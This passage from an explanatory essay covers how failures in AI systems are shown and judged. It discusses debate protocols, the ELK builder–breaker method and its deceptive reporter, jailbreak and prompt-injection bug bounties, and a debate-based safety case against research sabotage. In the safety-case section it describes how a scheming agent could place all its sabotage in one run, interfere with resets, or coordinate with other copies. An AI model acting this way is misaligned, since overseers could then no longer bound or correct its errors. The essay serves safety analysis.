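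This guarantee applies to each question separately, while prover-estimator debate only works on average over many questions. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, whereas in the earlier protocol Bob has to adapt his strategy to Alice's.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgement only as an oracle. To be right with probability 1 − δ, Bob and the judge together need at least (1 − 2δ)ρ^d answers from the oracle. An argument in which all 10,000 steps must be right has a sensitivity of 10,000, so being right 95% of the time takes at least 9,000 answers. Writing the argument out moves nearly all of the work from the judge to Bob, but it doesn't avoid this limit, because Bob's own predictions of human judgement also count as answers.

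### A debate about a classifier

Suppose Alice claims that a classifier has a failing input within distance ε of most images in a collection of a million. She and Bob agree on the collection and on how to measure distance. An input counts as failing if the classifier is wrong about what the altered image shows. The judge can look at images and run the classifier a few times.

Alice's simplest option is to show the inputs. Suppose she lists altered versions of 90% of the photographs before the judge picks any to check. If at most half of the photographs have a failing input close enough, at least 40 of every 90 entries are wrong. A judge who checks eight entries at random then has less than a 1% chance of seeing only correct ones. To check an entry, the judge measures its distance from the original photograph, runs the classifier and looks at the picture.

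Bob can challenge any entry, for example by claiming that the altered stop sign is too blurred to have a right answer, and the judge can settle the challenge by looking at the image. He can't use the length of the list to avoid naming a specific entry. Alice's argument is also very stable, with ρ = 2.25, because nearly half of her examples would have to be wrong to overturn it. But if she can produce failures for only 30% of the photographs, neither side has won, because the other 70% may have failures nearby that her attack missed.

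She might instead rely on Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorem that, in a concentrated space, even a small set of errors is close to most inputs. A program such as Lean can check the proof, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend for the mathematical parts of a debate. The judge can check the classifier's error rate by testing it on random photographs. If the classifier gets 50 out of 1,000 wrong, its error rate is very unlikely to be below 3%.

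The remaining premise is that photographs are concentrated. Alice can't establish this with examples, but Bob can refute it with a single set that barely expands, as researchers have done for CIFAR-10. The judge can check Bob's set by sampling photographs and measuring how many lie within ε of it. This defeats Alice's argument, but her conclusion could still be true, because this classifier's errors may be spread out so that most photographs are close to an error.

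If Bob can't find such a set, he is in the same position as the honest debaters in the physics experiments. He may be sure that an exception exists but be unable to produce one. Under Li and colleagues' protocol, he wouldn't need to produce one. A premise that a single exception can overturn is far too sensitive, and Alice would lose for relying on it even if photographs really were concentrated.

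Alice's last option is to prove that the failure set is large, using the hashing protocol. The judge checks a few hundred failing inputs that match random targets, and Bob can dispute whether each is a failure. His best reply is to accept the count and ask where the failures are. A classifier could be right about every photograph, and about everything within ε of one, while labelling all meaningless static "stop sign". Alice's claim would then be false even though the classifier failed on almost the whole space of possible images.

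She could close this gap by counting photographs that have a failing input nearby, instead of counting failing inputs. For each target, she would return a photograph and its altered version, and the judge would check the hash, the distance and the failure. A claim about most photographs doesn't need this method, since eight random checks of her list are enough. The method would be useful if she claimed that one in a million computer-generated images had a failure nearby, because the judge could draw thousands of images at random without finding one.

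## What audits and safety cases accept as evidence of failure

A debate judge only has to decide whether a claim is true, but researchers and companies also have to decide what to do about a possible failure. The evidence they ask for depends on how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

### Failures that nobody has seen

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) reject a method of training AI as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what security cameras would show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. But the video could also look good if a plan replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with a camera. To predict that video correctly, the system's prediction model would have to account for the tampering.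 The researchers therefore want to train a "reporter" that answers questions about what the model knows, such as whether the diamond is still there.

They treat the search for a training method as a game between a builder and a breaker.

1. The builder proposes a method, such as training the reporter on easy cases in which people are sure of the right answer.
2. The breaker describes a possible situation, including how the prediction model reasons and how people label the examples.
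3. The builder describes the honest reporter that the method ought to produce there.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the method could produce instead. One example is a reporter that predicts what a person would say after watching the video. It gets every easy case right, so training can't tell it from an honest one, but it gives the wrong answer whenever the tampering would fool a person.
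5. The builder can argue that the breaker's story is implausible. If the story survives, the builder needs a new method.

The breaker doesn't have to train the bad reporter or show that it is likely. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* says such situations "may or may not come up in practice". But the breaker does have to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. An isoperimetric theorem can't meet these conditions, because it shows only that errors are close to most inputs. The breaker explains how a model could fail, whereas an existence theorem shows only that real models do fail, if its assumptions hold.

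Christiano and colleagues set this standard because they fear that a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, before anyone has time to develop another. The standard also lets them work quickly, because imagining a failure takes less time than running an experiment.

In his essay *My research methodology*, Christiano describes his search for a method with no plausible failure story. Many people objected that this was impossible because every method must fail under some conditions. He replied that he put the chance of finding such a method at 25–50%, and admitted that feasibility was one of his biggest concerns. He would also count explaining why no method can work as a success.

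Others objected that the neural networks in Christiano's stories reason in unrealistically simple ways. He replied that no method he had seen needs a model to be complex to work, so a method that fails for simple reasoning will probably fail for complicated reasoning too. He does drop stories that turn out to be impossible. In one, a model simulated the world atom by atom, including the computer it was running on, which no computer can do. But the same difficulty arose in a more plausible version, where the model used concepts simpler than atoms but still alien to people, so he still counted the difficulty against the method.

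He accepts that experiments matter and thinks there may be a 50% chance that theory produces no big insights and only experiments count.

The standard suits early research, where trusting a bad method could be far worse than losing some time by rejecting a good one. It wouldn't help anyone decide whether to release a particular model, because people can imagine a failure for any model.

### Failures that companies pay for

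Anthropic, like other technology companies, pays outsiders who report faults in its products. Under the terms of its security bounty, dated 7 May 2026, researchers "must validate all vulnerabilities and provide a working proof of concept". Anthropic pays nothing for a report that is too vague to reproduce, and may close theoretical reports written by AI. If several vulnerabilities have the same underlying cause, it pays once. It may pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a risk in its documentation, which is the closest the bounty comes to rewarding a general warning.

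These rules save staff from investigating claims that take almost no effort to make. Under them, the pigeonhole proof that SHA-256 has collisions would not earn a bounty. But the 2005 attack on SHA-1 probably wouldn't either, though it came 12 years before anyone found a collision. A company that acted only on reports that qualify for a bounty would therefore sometimes act too late.

Anthropic has separate bounties for flaws in its software and computer systems and for harmful answers from its models. The second, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably makes a model break the rules across a wide range of questions. One harmful answer isn't enough to earn a reward. Participants receive a set of dangerous questions about biology, and the payment depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. A successful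 participant has therefore shown a high failure rate on a stated set of questions, as well as individual failures.

Because a chat model's answers vary, a failure may not recur when someone checks it. Under the Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI introduced in March 2026, researchers who report that an outsider's text can hijack a user's AI agent must show that the hijacking is "reproducible at least 50% of the time". They may use only their own test accounts as victims, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*.

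The 50% threshold makes reports easy to check, but it excludes failures that matter. An attacker whose method works one time in ten has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts.

A reproducible failure can also be trivial. Anthropic proposed a framework for grading jailbreaks in 2026, pointing out that companies and governments had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity.

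### Contradicting a claim and undermining its support

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A critic can challenge one of its claims by giving evidence that the claim is false (which the philosopher John Pollock called a rebutting defeater) or by showing that the evidence for the claim is too weak (an undercutting defeater).

Suppose a developer claims that a classifier misreads at most one stop sign in 10,000, because it read 30,000 test photographs correctly. If a critic tests another 30,000 random photographs and finds 20 errors, the critic has shown that the classifier is worse than the developer claimed. If the critic instead discovers that the developer took all the test photographs in daylight, the claim may still be true, but the developer no longer has good grounds for it. Either finding is a reason not to accept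 the safety case as it stands.

The effect of an existence theorem depends on what the developer claimed. The table compares this effect with that of a witness, assuming the theorem's premises hold for the system.

| Claim in the safety case | Effect of a proof that some failing input exists | Effect of one failing input that anyone can check |
|---|---|---|
| No input makes the system fail | Contradicts the claim | Contradicts the claim |
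| At most one input in 10,000 makes it fail | None | None, if the input is rare |
| No failure will occur in the first million uses | None | Undermines the claim, because someone may send that input |
| No attacker with a stated budget can find a failure | None | Contradicts the claim, if the finder kept to the budget |

A theorem can weaken a safety case more if it proves more than the existence of a failing input. Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on hallucination contradicts any claim of a lower rate for a model that meets their assumptions. The work on planted failures undermines a case that relies on an auditor having found nothing, because no efficient auditor could have found them. Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorem undermines a case that applies an error rate measured on ordinary inputs to inputs an attacker chooses.

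### A safety case that allows for errors

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, sets out how a developer might argue that an AI agent won't sabotage research inside an AI company. The imagined agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It might run for 12 hours, do work that would take a human a week or two and send out a research paper, after which the developer resets the data centre. The argument depends on four claims.

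1. Training by debate has taught the agent to play the debate game close to optimally.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate at or below a limit, ε.
4. In this setting, an agent with an error rate of at most ε can't cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues expect errors from the start. They assume that each one is as harmful as the agent could make it, because nobody can tell which errors the human judges will miss. They argue that the agent would need at least Z bad actions to get a seriously misleading paper past the checks, and that it will take fewer than Z in one run.

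For example, suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run, ε is 0.1%, and sabotage needs 30 bad actions. The agent then takes ten bad actions per run on average. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in one run is about one in four million.

But an agent that wanted to cause harm wouldn't make independent errors. It could take only bad actions in one run out of 1,000 and act perfectly in the rest, and its average error rate would still be 0.1%, so the limit has to hold within every run. Buhl and colleagues rely on frequent retraining to keep the rate down and on the resets to stop errors from building up. They acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the resets, or that separate copies might coordinate without communicating.

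A theorem showing that the agent must be wrong about something doesn't affect this argument, because the developer has already allowed for errors. A critic would have to show that the error rate is above ε, that fewer than Z bad actions are enough, or that the evidence for one of the four claims is weak.

Buhl and colleagues list many challenges of the last kind. For instance, developers can compare human judgements with known answers in mathematics, but people may judge less well where nobody can check the answer. Obfuscated arguments threaten the second claim, and the team hoped that prover-estimator debate would solve this problem. A safety case that cited the 2025 proof for that protocol would have lost some support when researchers found the mistake in the proof, even if the agent's error rate was as low as the developer claimed. The corrected proof would then have restored some of that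 support.

The team doesn't think anyone could make a strong case of this kind with current techniques. They don't know how to guarantee that a model isn't avoiding successful strategies during training so that training won't reinforce them. They also left some of the evidence boxes in their diagrams empty.

Their argument applies only to *low-stakes* settings, where the harm from any one decision, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. If a single error would be a catastrophe, retraining comes too late. With ε at 0.1%, the agent in the example could cause ten catastrophes in every run. A developer would then have to claim that the agent makes no catastrophic errors, and a theorem that such an error exists would contradict that claim.

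But the theorem would have to be about catastrophic errors. A proof that an agent will get some question wrong doesn't show that it will ever destroy a power station. Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorem covers any undesired event, but it assumes that the event already has some probability, which this developer would deny.

The developer could also make the weaker claim that catastrophic errors are too rare for one to be likely during the system's lifetime. An existence theorem doesn't contradict that, but the developer would need evidence of an extremely low failure rate.

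### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers face this problem with the software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failure during a 10-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. If failures arrive at a constant rate, a system that just meets this limit averages 10 billion hours between failures. The table gives the expected time before testers see a failure.

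| Copies running at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, note that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems. One failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below a required limit would take a test about three times as long as the average time between failures at that limit, with no failures during the test.

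They also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from the faults they find and fix. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years at ten tests a second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a period without failures should lead someone to believe. For an observer with no earlier opinion about the system, the probability that it will run for a further time t, after running for a time t₀ without failing, is

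t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of running for the next 10 hours without failing is about 99%, far below the 99.9999999% that Butler and Finelli's example requires. An observer would have to see a billion hours without failure to expect an even chance of another billion.

An observer who already trusts the system needs less testing, but Littlewood and Strigini found that trust hard to justify. Their formula gives a new product only an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, of meeting its reliability target when ten earlier products of the same development method all met theirs. They also warn that a proof may contain mistakes, and that it applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match reality. The geometric theorems about classifiers also rely on a formal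 description, which may not match the photographs people apply them to.

Running several independently written programs and taking a vote helps less than it would if their failures were independent. If one program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so the others are more likely to fail on it too. Buhl and colleagues' final check could have the same problem. They propose debating each paper several times and using it only if every debate finds it true. If each debate wrongly passed a false paper 10% of the time, and the debates were independent, all six of six debates would pass it one time in a million. But if the paper contains a mistake that people reliably overlook, all six could miss it.

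Both papers undermine claims of extreme reliability that rest on testing, but they leave the true failure rate unknown, so neither shows that any particular program fails too often. Proving that a program has a fault wouldn't show that either. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A regulator who banned every program with a fault would ban nearly all software, including some that is extremely reliable.

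Safety engineers still use statistical testing. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics and software, highly recommends it for validating systems at the most demanding safety level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognises that such tests can't easily demonstrate extremely high reliability.

Testers can cover much more operating time when a system makes few decisions and each test runs quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the million years of testing would shrink to 1.3 years. Developers can similarly shorten testing by running many copies of a language model at once. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers also have to decide whether each output is right. Even at one input a day, their example needs about 400 million tests,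 far too many for people to judge one by one.

### Official guidance that expects some failures

Developers who sign the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) agree to report serious incidents. They also agree to set criteria for acceptable risk, with a margin for uncertainty, and to release a model only if they judge that it meets those criteria. They don't have to claim that the model never fails, so a proof that it must fail on some input wouldn't contradict their judgement. A critic could make a stronger case by showing that the margin is too small for the failures their tests would miss.

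According to Buhl and colleagues, by 2025 Google DeepMind had committed in its safety framework to writing safety cases for future models that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI had committed in theirs to writing similar documents.

Some official advice starts from the view that developers may never eliminate a whole class of failure. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), took this position on prompt injection, in which a language model treats text from an outsider as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* compares it with the older problem of SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it receives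 everything as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next.

David C therefore thinks it "very possible" that developers will never fully prevent prompt injection. His reasoning shows that the remedy used for databases isn't available for these models, and that current defences only make a model less likely to confuse instructions with data. It doesn't prove that an attacker can hijack every system. The broken defences that Nasr and colleagues examined support his view. His argument is also better than Vassilev's appeal to incompleteness because it identifies what the models lack.

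The NCSC advises developers to limit the damage from a successful attack by using ordinary software, which follows fixed rules, to restrict what the system can do. When a model reads text from an outsider, it should lose any powers that the outsider doesn't have. For example, a model that reads emails from strangers shouldn't be able to use privileged tools. David C also advises developers to log what the system does, because failed attempts to use a tool may be an early sign of an attack.

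Marking outside text as data can make attacks harder. Lists of forbidden phrases are much less reliable, because an attacker can always reword a request. David C tells buyers to beware of any product whose makers claim it stops prompt injection, and to look for suppliers who understand how their product reduces the risk. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be the wrong technology for it.
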